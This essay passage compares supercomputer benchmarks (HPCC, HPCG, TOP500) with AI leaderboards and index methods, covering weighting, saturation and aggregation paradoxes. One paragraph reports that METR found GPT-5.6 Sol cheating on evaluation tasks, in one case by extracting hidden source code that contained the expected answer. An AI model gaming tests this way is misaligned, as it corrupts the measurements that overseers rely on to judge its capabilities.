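With equal weights, Fugaku scores higher than Aurora, 0.46 to 0.36. If HPL counts for 80%, Aurora scores higher, 0.42 to 0.31. The totals are equal when HPL's weight is about 65%, and Fugaku leads at any lower weight.

Neither an HPL weight above 65% nor one below it is obviously unreasonable, and the threshold itself depends on other choices. Without the scaling step, a difference of 570 petaflop/s on HPL would far outweigh a difference of 10 on HPCG, and Fugaku would win only if HPL's weight were below 2%. The choice of scale therefore affects the ranking as the weights do, but less visibly. Aurora's HPCG run also used only part of the machine, and scaling up its score in proportion, as before, lowers the threshold from 65% to 38%.

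A user who knows the job mix can avoid the arbitrary part by adding up times instead of scores. Suppose every operation in the user's programs runs at either the machine's HPL speed or its HPCG speed. Fugaku is slower than Aurora on the first kind and faster on the second. It finishes first overall once just over 1% of the operations are the second kind, because those take so much longer. (With Aurora's HPCG result scaled up, the figure is about 7%.) Many users could work out whether their programs exceed that threshold, but their answers would differ, which was Dongarra's point.

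Yet the TOP500 already uses a weighted total, with 100% of the weight on HPL and zero on every other test. Few people would defend those weights as a description of scientific computing. The HPCC team avoided an arbitrary decision by declining to choose better ones, but it left the public with a ranking whose weights were worse than most of the alternatives. Equal weights, for example, would have been wrong for many users but still closer to most of their needs than LINPACK alone. This is the best argument against the team's decision, although it assumes that a second total would have attracted attention.

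### Submissions, awards and the last release

David Bailey, a member of the HPCC team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, worried about participation from the start. He told Hachman in 2004 that the team had called the party, but "now can we get anyone to come?" He feared the effort might die if computer makers found flaws in the tests or thought them too much work.

The HPC Challenge (HPCC) suite attracted submissions at first. Cray submitted the first optimised run in April 2004, from an X1 machine at Oak Ridge, and by that November the major manufacturers had results in the public database. Each entry needed a base run with the code as supplied, to show how an existing program would perform without rewriting. Operators could add a second run with tuned code if they described their changes. According to Dongarra and Luszczek, computing centres around the world also required HPCC results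 from companies bidding to sell them machines. The website often received more than 100,000 hits a month, but people downloaded the source code only a little over 1,000 times a year.

From 2005 an annual competition gave the suite some publicity. It had four performance prizes, one each for HPL, STREAM, RandomAccess and FFT, and a prize for elegant programming, but none for the best machine overall. In 2007 the performance prizes were worth $750 each, and the awards were scheduled for an hour at lunchtime during the November supercomputing conference (HPC Challenge, 2007).

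The 2011 competition shows how much less operators cared about HPCC than about the TOP500. Japan's K computer won all four performance prizes with an HPL result of 2,118 teraflop/s, though it had reached 10,510 on the TOP500. Dongarra and Luszczek explain that the operators used 147,456 of the machine's cores for HPCC and 705,024 for the TOP500. There was so little competition that the smaller number was enough to win, and the operators had no reason to give HPCC the whole machine. HPC Challenge's *Awards* (2011) shows that even 1,600 teraflop/s would have taken the HPL prize, and that the closest contest was RandomAccess, where the K computer scored 121 GUPS against 117 for the runner-up.

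Activity then declined. The newest item on HPC Challenge's home page is from June 2012. The latest release listed on its *Source Code Distribution* page is version 1.5.0, from March 2016, which fixed a memory leak, corrected a fault that made some STREAM results appear as zero, and removed some warnings. The last awards session HPC Challenge records was at the November 2016 conference.

The K computer, then five years old, again won all four performance prizes that year, according to RIKEN, the Japanese institute that ran it. China's Sunway TaihuLight, then the TOP500 leader, was about nine times as fast on HPL and would have easily won the HPL prize with a full-scale entry. By the end, people could no longer use HPCC to compare the world's best-known supercomputer with the others, because it was absent from the results.

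### A companion with one number

In 2007 Dongarra planned to add a sparse-matrix test to HPCC. *Toward a New Metric for Ranking High Performance Computing Systems* (Dongarra and Heroux, 2013) instead proposed a separate sparse-matrix benchmark, HPCG, a memory-heavy test that TOP500 now publishes beside HPL. Michael Heroux, of Sandia National Laboratories, originally wrote HPCG's base code for teaching, according to insideHPC's *HPCG Benchmark offers a alternative way to rank Top Computers* (2018).

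Dongarra and Heroux argued that in the early 1990s LINPACK's ranking of machines correlated strongly with the ranking that full applications would have given. The correlation weakened as arithmetic sped up more than data movement, and especially as accelerators such as graphics processors spread. Their example was Titan, the TOP500 leader of November 2012, whose 18,688 nodes each had a conventional processor and a graphics processor. In the HPL run, the graphics processors did all the floating-point work and held all the data. Real applications newly moved to Titan typically ran only on the conventional processors at first and then shifted selected calculations to the graphics processors, so HPL measured a way of using Titan that many of its users had not yet reached.

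HPCG's designers required the new benchmark to rank machines as real applications would, and to reward only design changes that helped those applications. It would report "a single timing result", along with supporting details. They wanted to keep HPL because of its historical importance and its value for outreach. HPCG would give an alternative ranking of the TOP500 machines, as the Green500 already did for energy efficiency.

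HPCG differed from HPCC in producing a single score and in being attached to an existing list. In *New HPC Benchmark Delivers Promising Results*, Hemsoth (2014) reported Dongarra's hope that HPCG would be relevant to a broad range of applications, "all defined within a single number". Operators adopted it fairly quickly, with 15 entries in the first ranking in June 2014 and 80 two years later (HPCG, 2016). The TOP500 site has HPCG rankings from November 2017 onwards (TOP500, 2026).

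HPCG kept part of the idea behind HPCC. Its developers describe HPL and HPCG as "bookends", meaning that most applications should perform somewhere between the two. This replaces the four-cornered chart with a line between two points. TOP500 likewise presents HPCG as a complement to HPL that gives "a fuller understanding of the machine". The list's readers now get a small profile of each machine, although HPL alone still decides the rank.

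### Why LINPACK kept the publicity

There is some direct testimony that the lack of a total score hurt HPCC. David Barkai, who worked on high-performance computing at Intel, told Hachman that LINPACK was "a tool for marketing people who like simple messages: 1, 2, 3", and added that its concise message also helped make a case for funding. HPCC could not supply such a message, because its results might show that one machine was best at FFT and another at RandomAccess. A laboratory director would then have to explain both tests to a minister or a member of Congress.

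The K computer's clean sweep in 2016 is evidence against putting too much weight on HPCC's lack of a total score. A machine that comes first on all four prize tests also comes first in any weighted total of them, so HPCC had an undisputed winner that year, and RIKEN could announce the result as simply as any TOP500 win. This doesn't seem to have helped HPCC, since its own site records no later awards. However, the sweep would have been more impressive if TaihuLight had competed, so missing entries may have hurt HPCC more than the lack of a total did.

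A single score is not enough to make a ranking as prominent as the TOP500. HPCG, the Green500 and the Graph500, which ranks machines by how fast they search through networks of linked data, each have one, but all get less attention. Fugaku held first place on HPCG until June 2025, three years after Frontier had displaced it at the top of the TOP500. During those three years, news reports generally called Frontier or its successor El Capitan the world's fastest supercomputer. This comparison is not based on a careful measurement of press coverage, but the difference is large enough to see without one.

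The TOP500's advantage comes partly from the length of its record. Bailey, although a member of the HPCC team, called the list "invaluable" because it held so much data that people could see trends in it. The TOP500 already had ten years of results when HPCC's first version appeared. Nobody could close that gap later by running HPCC on the older machines, because most of them were no longer in operation. The long record also gives reporters news. Ma (2026), in *China’s LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks*, described LineShine as returning China to the top after nine years, a comparison that requires a list that existed nine years ago and used the same test.

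The TOP500 also benefits from its schedule. New editions come out every June and November at large conferences, which gives journalists a date and a result. Hemsoth observed that the world pays close attention to supercomputing twice a year, even when it ignores the subject in between. HPCC accepted results continuously. This kept its database more up to date, and some machines had better HPL scores there than on the TOP500, but small updates every few weeks rarely make news. HPCC's one annual event was the lunchtime awards session. A regular schedule is not sufficient, though, since new HPCG and Green500 rankings now come out with the TOP500 and have not displaced it.

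HPL is also easier to run. HPCC includes HPL and six other tests, and HPC Challenge's *FAQ* requires operators to run all of them in a single run. The whole suite was meant to take at most twice as long as HPL alone. Some parts scaled badly. Testing every pair of processors for the slowest link would have meant almost 11 billion pairs on the largest machine in the database, so the developers limited the test to a sample. Tuning for seven tests also takes more staff time than tuning for one, and a change that helps one test may not help another. The extra time and work probably reduced the number of entries, but they are unlikely to have decided the outcome, because operators accept days of preparation and hours of machine time for HPL when they think a high rank is worth it. The K computer's operators could evidently have run HPCC on more of their machine but had no reason to.

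The remaining explanation is prestige, which is hard to separate from the others because it reinforces itself. Governments want to lead the TOP500 because it is well known, and it is well known partly because governments compete to lead it. Xinhua's report on the November 2026 list put LineShine's TOP500 rank in the headline and its first place on HPCG in a later sentence. An HPCG win adds to the story when the same machine leads both lists, but to report that win alone, journalists would have to explain sparse equations, whereas readers already understand "world's fastest supercomputer". Once the press had accepted the TOP500 as the authority on that title, the organizers of a second ranking had to offer a different title or dispute the TOP500's.

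Dongarra and Heroux made a similar judgement when they kept HPL for its outreach value. Dongarra had done the most to publicise the benchmark's faults, but HPCwire's *Alternatives Emerge as Linpack Loses Ground* (2013) reported that he did not want to eliminate it, partly because of its "reach and recognition".

The second premise is therefore too strong. The lack of a total probably made HPCC harder to publicise, and it may have ruled out any chance of replacing LINPACK. But HPCG had a total, the same well-known promoter and a place on the TOP500's own site, and it became a companion to LINPACK instead of a replacement. If HPCC had published a total in 2003, it would most likely have become a better-known companion too. HPCG's comparative success also suggests that a more practical way to get a second result read is to print it next to the score that people already look up.

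## The kinds of AI leaderboard and which of them get attention

The third premise of the argument from LINPACK is that AI leaderboards resemble LINPACK in the respects that matter. This premise groups together leaderboards that score models in very different ways. Some report the percentage of correct answers on a single test. Others turn people's votes into a rating, estimate the length of task a model can handle, or combine results from many tests into an index. A few list many results without an overall score.

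### One test, one percentage

FrontierMath is the closest of these to LINPACK in form. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built it from original problems written by mathematicians. Each problem has an exact answer, often a large number, that a program can check and a model is unlikely to guess. Epoch AI keeps nearly all the problems unpublished so that the answers stay out of training data. The problems come in four tiers of difficulty, and the hardest, Tier 4, had 50 research-level problems when it launched in July 2025.

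The score is the share of problems a model solves. Like an HPL result, it is a narrow measure that people read as a sign of wider capability. It is also coarser than an HPL result. With 50 problems, each one is worth two percentage points, so a gap of two or four points between models can easily be luck.

### Votes between two answers

Arena, formerly LMArena and before that Chatbot Arena, ranks models by visitors' votes instead of an answer key. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and elsewhere started it in 2023, and Chiang, Zheng and colleagues described the method in *Chatbot Arena* (2024). A visitor types any request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals which models they were. Because people judge the answers, Arena can cover poems, advice and other work that no program can mark.

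Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired contests that two statisticians published in 1952. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the chance that a voter prefers A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

If A has 1,500 points and B has 1,400, the exponent is −0.25, 10 to that power is 0.56, and A's chance of beating B is 1/1.56, or 64%. Arena chooses the ratings that make the actual votes most likely. Only differences between ratings matter, since adding 1,000 points to every model would leave every probability unchanged.

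Small leads mean very little. A model 10 points ahead should win 51.4% of its contests, and telling that apart from a coin toss would take about 4,600 direct votes between the two models. (Votes against other models also help to place them, so Arena can manage with fewer.)

The formula gives each model one rating for all purposes. If model A writes better programs and model B writes better poems, their order depends on how many visitors ask for programs. Dongarra refused to choose weights for the seven HPCC tests because different users need different weights. Arena's weights depend on what its visitors ask, which may differ from what a hospital or a bank needs. Developers can also tune models to win votes, as supercomputer operators tune their machines for HPL.

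### The length of a task

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, expresses a model's ability in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, called the *50% time horizon*, which is the time people usually take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the calculation starts with skilled professionals who attempt the tasks against the clock. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

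P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. With a horizon of two hours and b = 1, the model should complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. This is mathematically the same curve as Arena's, with a task in place of the opposing model and human time in place of its rating.

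The unit is easy to understand but also easy to misread. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's odds of success can also be well above or below even on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

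The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Nearly all are self-contained, and a program can check whether the agent succeeded. METR warns that real work is messier and that agents do worse on it. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports an estimate of the gap by the investor and author Ramez Naam, who used internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At 80% success, Naam estimated the horizon on real tasks at about nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. This is one person's calculation from data that METR did not collect, but a gap that large is hard to explain by noise alone.

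Multiplying a task's length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between two and 30 minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

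### Indexes and long tables

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a composite index that draws on dozens of benchmarks. How much readers can trust such an index depends on how it combines the benchmark scores.

The nearest AI equivalent of HPCC is *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), which Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University published in 2022. They tested 30 models on 42 kinds of task. Besides accuracy, they measured six properties, including how well a model's confidence matched its success rate and how often it produced toxic text. As with HPCC, much of the benefit came from running the same tests under the same conditions. Before HELM, developers had tested each model on an average of 18% of the core tasks, and the team raised this to 96%.

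HELM did not combine its scores for the seven properties into a total, but it allowed more ranking than HPCC did. Within a property such as accuracy, its tables showed how often each model beat the others. In 2025 the Stanford team released a newer edition, HELM Capabilities, which ranks models by average score.

AI companies also publish profiles, usually announcing a new model with a long table of test results, often beside those of competitors. HPC Challenge required operators to complete all seven tests in a single run, whereas AI companies choose which tests to report and can change the selection with each release. A company's table gives readers more information than a single score would, but they cannot tell whether a test is missing because it was irrelevant or because the result was unflattering.

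### Which figures people quote

No published study seems to count how often the press, companies or officials quote each kind of ranking. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but it covers only companies. It examined 61 reports that major developers released between January 2022 and November 2025 and found 190 different benchmarks in them. So companies mostly publish profiles of many scores, though this does not show which score they put in the headline or which one reporters copy.

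The evidence on press attention is only anecdotal, and much of it concerns METR's chart of time horizons against release dates. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), a general news story on a local radio station's site, describes the technology world's fixation on the graph. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, called it "the most famous chart in AI". Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople reposting it endlessly, and acknowledges that Transformer itself often cites it. These writers have an interest in AI measurement, so they may overestimate how many other people have seen the chart. The examples still show that a figure can become well known within about a year, since Kwa and colleagues proposed the measure only in March 2025.

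News reports on METR's chart usually open with the trend, rather than with whatever is in first place, as reports on the TOP500 usually do. Coast FM gave the horizon's doubling time as roughly seven months, while Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gave it as four months. The difference depends largely on which years the trend line covers.

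METR warns readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models. After the May 2026 update, the chart still had no figures for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3.

The chart's success also bears on why LINPACK kept its publicity, because it supports the view that a simple message helps a measure spread. METR had no long-established list to attach its results to and no fixed schedule, with updates up to May 2026 coming from one day to ten weeks apart. But it had one figure per model, in a unit that needs little explanation. "A week of human work" is about as easy to repeat as "the world's fastest supercomputer". However, METR also benefited from publishing when public interest in AI was very high.

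Officials also use benchmarks, but the evidence does not show that they favor one leaderboard. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer on AI policy, calls METR's chart a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a government-commissioned review of the science. In slides on their saturation study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act as an example of a governance decision that depends on benchmarks. That article allows benchmarks as evidence that a model poses systemic risk but does not name any. Its numerical threshold is the amount of computation used in training, not a test score.

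### Tests that fill up

The largest difference from LINPACK is what happens to the figure as the systems improve.

| Ranking | What the figure reports | What happens as systems improve |
|---|---|---|
| TOP500 | Operations per second on HPL | No maximum, and operators can enlarge the problem |
| FrontierMath | Percentage of problems solved | Stops at 100% |
| Arena | Rating from votes | No maximum, but gaps shrink if voters cannot tell the best answers apart |
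| METR's time horizon | Human working time | No maximum, but estimates become unreliable near the longest tasks |
| Composite index | One figure from many tests | Needs a supply of harder tests |
| HELM and company tables | Many separate results | Each test fills up at its own pace |

An HPL score is a rate, so it has no fixed maximum, and an operator with a bigger machine can increase the number of equations, n. The first version of LINPACK was fixed at 100 equations. Most AI tests are still fixed in this way, and nobody can produce a harder research problem in mathematics, with a known answer, by changing one number.

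HPL also ranks machines by speed. Every machine on the TOP500 has to pass HPL's accuracy check, so all 500 would tie if the list scored only correct answers. Most AI tests do score only correct answers, so they no longer separate the best models once those models get nearly everything right.

Scores on FrontierMath rose very quickly. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The next model can gain at most 2.4 points, however much better it is at mathematics. By contrast, LineShine raised the HPL record by 22% when it overtook El Capitan, and later machines can keep raising it because HPL has no maximum score.

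Epoch AI describes the general pattern as an S-curve. Models far too weak for a test score about as well as guessing, or 25% on four-option questions, while models far too strong for it score close to 100%. The test is useful for comparing models only when their scores fall on the slope between these levels, and fast progress makes that period short.

### How many tests have filled up

Akhtar and colleagues tried to measure how common saturation is. They took the five best scores on each of 60 text-based benchmarks and compared the gap between first and fifth with the gap that chance could produce. With s₁ and s₅ for those two scores as fractions, and N for the effective number of questions, they calculate

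R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/N + s₅(1 − s₅)/N ]

and then a saturation index, S = exp(−R²). The index is near 1 when the top five are almost level and near 0 when they are far apart. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark highly saturated when S is at least 0.7. By this standard 29 of the 60 qualified, 14 of them with an index of at least 0.9.

The result depends heavily on N. A standard calculation would set N to the number of questions, but Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of that number so that a few enormous tests do not dominate. On a 400-question test where the best model scores 92% and the fifth scores 88%, their method sets N to 20, which gives an R of 0.42 and an S of 0.84, counted as high saturation. Setting N to 400 instead gives an R of 1.89 and an S of 0.03, counted as low. When the team switched to the actual number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in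 the same one of five saturation bands, although most of the others moved only to a neighbouring band and the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.92. Their ranking of benchmarks by saturation is therefore much more reliable than their finding that about half are saturated.

The index also measures only whether the top models' scores are close together, not whether they are close to 100%. If five models all scored about 30%, the index would be high even though scores could still rise a lot. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and acknowledge that it is often hard to tell from saturation in practice. Some of the 29 benchmarks may be stagnant, so fewer than 29 may be full in the sense that FrontierMath Tier 4 is.

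Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. That difference was not statistically significant on its own, but when all the factors were analyzed together, age and a small number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Keeping the questions secret made no measurable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence against secrecy. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

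### METR at the top of its range

A time horizon has no maximum in principle, but METR needs tasks long enough to measure it. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. METR added longer ones in January 2026, and by the end of February its *Progress Report* (2026) described even the larger set as "now nearly saturated".

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, advised against taking the 12-hour figure literally. In May, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks were that long.

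Five tasks do little to distinguish a model with a 12-hour horizon from one with a 24-hour horizon. On the simplified curve with b = 1, the first should complete 43% of 16-hour tasks and the second 60%, or about two out of five compared with three out of five. Shorter tasks add some information, but both models complete most of them.

With so few long tasks, the result can also depend heavily on how individual runs are scored. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated in the same setup. In one example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if those runs counted as failures, 71 hours (with an interval from 13 to 11,400) if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.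 Claude Mythos Preview had earlier reached at least 16 hours, so GPT-5.6 Sol was either behind it or possibly far ahead, depending on the scoring rule.

METR released a new version on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new set has much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Faisal reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. But most of the human times in the new set are estimates, because timing people on such tasks is slow and expensive. To time two experts on each of fifty 32-hour tasks, for example, METR would have to pay for 3,200 hours of work.

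The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's chart is therefore much better evidence about how fast AI is improving than about which of two leading models is ahead.

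### A succession of tests

HPL always produces a ranking, but critics complain that the ranking may be irrelevant to a given user's work. That criticism does not carry over directly to saturated AI tests, where the remaining differences between the best models are mostly noise. A ranking of frontier models on such a test may mislead even about the work the test was designed to measure.

One response is to compare how models solve a test instead of whether they do, much as HPL times machines that all get the right answer. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study from LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and others, tried this on past models. The researchers used only correct solutions to tasks that the three best earlier models had all solved. They had a language model compare these solutions in pairs, then used the comparisons to predict how well 16 newer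 models would do on harder tasks. The prediction error was 5.3 times smaller than if they had assumed that every new model matched the earlier average. In mathematics and science, however, the method did no better than that assumption in four of ten periods, and language models from late 2024, used as judges, underestimated the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The method is therefore least dependable when people most want a measurement, which is when a new kind of model appears.

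The usual response is to write a new test. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported on 8 July that Epoch AI had started tracking nine more benchmarks in June and another 13 since. Two weeks earlier, Epoch AI and METR had launched MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild whole programs from scratch, some tens of thousands of lines long, and the best model already scored 56%.

AI therefore has a succession of headline tests, while supercomputing has had a single series since 1993. LineShine's HPL score can be compared directly with the CM-5's, but comparing a FrontierMath score with a result on a test from 2021 requires some way of linking the two. Arena is a partial exception because it has used much the same kind of vote since 2023, although its visitors and their requests have changed.

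One advantage of the turnover is that old AI models are often still available to test, unlike the supercomputers that came before HPCC. When METR introduced the time horizon in 2025, it measured models going back to 2019. A new AI test can start with several years of results, so a better test is at less of a disadvantage than HPCC was.

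## How many test results are combined into one AI score

AI evaluators who publish a composite index provide the kind of total that HPCC's developers withheld. The evaluators have a reason that did not apply to supercomputers: models approach the maximum score on AI tests so quickly that tracking progress over several years requires combining many tests. But there are several ways to combine results, and the choice can change which of two models ranks higher.

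Suppose model A scores 90, 45 and 50 on three tests, and model B scores 60 on all three. A is much stronger on the first test and weaker on the other two.

### Weighted averages

The simplest index multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results, the formula Dongarra rejected for HPCC. With equal weights, A gets 61.7 and B gets 60. If the second and third tests have equal weights, A stays ahead as long as the first test has more than 29% of the total weight.

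Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, calculates its Intelligence Index as a weighted average of test results. The current version, 5.0.1, has nine tests in four categories, and each category makes up 25% of the score.

| Category | Test | Task | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Parts of long business projects with thousands of source files | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Routine work across several office applications | 5% |
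| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source programs that a maintainer would accept | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical tasks on a command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Research tasks on a command line | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Factual questions: 10% for correct answers, 5% for not making answers up | 15% |
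| General | HLE-Diamond | 1,000 difficult questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge | 10% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Intelligence Index with 65 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second in mid-November, five points above its predecessor, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

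Most of these tests produce a percentage, but AA-Briefcase produces a rating similar to Arena's. Artificial Analysis converts it with the formula

(rating − 500) / 2000,

and counts anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. A lead of 100 rating points therefore adds 5 percentage points to the test result and 0.75 points to the index. If the formula divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead would add 1.5 points. AA-Briefcase would then have twice as much influence on the ranking, though its official weight would still be 15%.

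The weights change often. In June 2026, the agents category, the forerunner of the knowledge work category, had a weight of 34% and general knowledge had 18%. In September they had 30% each, and since October all four categories have had 25%. Artificial Analysis has published nine versions of the index since January, and none of the tests in January's version remains in its original form.

In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the AI models that grade the answers, and the rankings stayed largely the same. Its September revisions had more effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra, and OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reported that Artificial Analysis at first found Astra's performance on the index "similar" to that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On 1 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had given Sol 61 points, two behind Claude Opus 5 and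 five behind Claude Fable 5.1. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped a saturated science test and added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, and Astra's lead over Sol became four points. After another revision within the next five days, Astra was six points ahead of Sol, two ahead of Opus 5 and level with Fable 5.1.

In the published results, Astra scored 19 percentage points higher than Sol on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which had a weight of 10%, so this test added 1.9 points to Astra's six-point lead. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 51% for Astra and 92% for Sol. This rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should admit that it doesn't know. It had a weight of 5%, so Astra's lower rate added another 2.1 points. Smaller gains on AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA, GDP.pdf and factual accuracy account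 for nearly all the rest. About a third of Astra's lead therefore came from making up fewer answers, which an index based only on correct answers would not have counted.

Artificial Analysis said it made the September changes to respond to rapid progress and to stop developers from gaming the tests. It had been planning new tests for months, and harder tests probably separate the best models more accurately. But it had already seen Astra's results when it brought the revision forward, so readers cannot rule out that the results influenced the decision. Setting revision dates in advance would remove that doubt.

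The revisions also lowered Fable 5.1's score from 66 to 53, although the model had not changed, so scores from different versions of the index are not comparable. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a separate Progress Index, which follows models over time on one continuous scale.

### Geometric means

The geometric mean multiplies the scores instead of adding them:

G = (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n)

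Model A's geometric mean is the cube root of 90 × 45 × 50, or 58.7. B's is 60, so B now leads. The ranking depends on the ratios between the two models' scores. A's score is 1.5 times B's on the first test but only 0.75 and 0.83 times B's on the others, and the product of the three ratios is 0.94, which is below 1 and so puts A behind.

Computer benchmarkers adopted the geometric mean because the arithmetic mean of relative results can rank computers differently depending on the reference machine. Fleming and Wallace (1986) argued in *How Not to Lie with Statistics* that the geometric mean is the right way to average results expressed relative to a reference machine. Suppose computer X runs two programs in 10 and 40 seconds, and computer Y runs each in 20 seconds. With X as the reference, Y's relative times are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so Y looks 25% slower. With Y as the reference,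 X's relative times are 0.5 and 2, so X looks 25% slower. The geometric mean of 2 and 0.5 is 1, so the computers tie whichever one is the reference. SPEC, the consortium behind a widely used set of processor benchmarks, combines its results with the geometric mean.

Although X and Y tie, Y finishes both programs in a total of 40 seconds and X takes 50, a difference many users would care about. Total time is the better measure for someone who runs each program equally often, as in the earlier calculation for Fugaku and Aurora.

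If AI test results are combined with a geometric mean, a model that scores zero on one very hard test gets zero overall, however well it does on the others. A rise from 1% to 2% on one test also counts as much as a rise from 50% to 100% on another. If most models score close to zero on a new test, a few lucky answers could therefore decide the overall ranking.

### Win rates

A model's mean win rate is the share of other models it beats on each test, averaged over all the tests. The size of the scores matters only in deciding which model wins. With only A and B in the comparison, B wins two of the three tests, so B's mean win rate is 67% and A's is 33%.

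Now suppose that evaluators add model C, which scores 70, 40 and 45, and model D, which scores 75, 42 and 48.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Average | Geometric mean | Win rate, A and B only | Win rate, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 45 | 50 | 61.7 | 58.7 | 33% | 78% |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 67% | 67% |
| C | 70 | 40 | 45 | 51.7 | 50.1 | – | 11% |
| D | 75 | 42 | 48 | 55.0 | 53.3 | – | 44% |

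A now leads on win rate, although neither A nor B has changed and B still beats A on two of the three tests. A beats both newcomers on every test, which gives it six more wins. B beats them on the second and third tests but loses to both on the first, so it gains only four. A finishes with seven wins out of nine and B with six.

This means two models on a real leaderboard can swap places because a third company released a model weaker than both. A developer could exploit this by submitting extra models that lose to its own best model on every test but beat a rival on the rival's weakest test. HELM's original tables had this problem, but the average scores in HELM Capabilities do not.

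### Arrow's theorem

The reversal follows a pattern that the economist Kenneth Arrow identified in voting systems in 1951. If the tests are voters and the models are candidates, each test submits a ranking and the index has to turn these into one overall ranking. Arrow's theorem concerns rules that use only the rankings and have to work whatever those rankings are. With three or more candidates, no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

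- If every voter prefers A to B, the overall ranking puts A above B.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how each voter ranks A against B, and not on where other candidates stand.
- No single voter decides the overall order regardless of the others.

The win rate meets the first and third conditions but fails the second, as the example shows. The TOP500 meets the first two but fails the third, because HPL alone determines the order of every pair of machines, regardless of their HPCG results, which makes it a dictator in Arrow's terms. One advantage of the TOP500 over a ranking by win rate is that adding a new machine can never reverse the order of two existing ones.

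Averages and geometric means avoid the theorem because they use the scores, not just the order. Adding C and D left A's and B's results on both measures unchanged. But both methods require a choice about how much a gain on one test counts relative to a gain on another. Before weighting, the average counts a one-point gain equally on every test, and the geometric mean counts a one-percent relative gain equally. Dongarra's objection to fixed weights applies to both.

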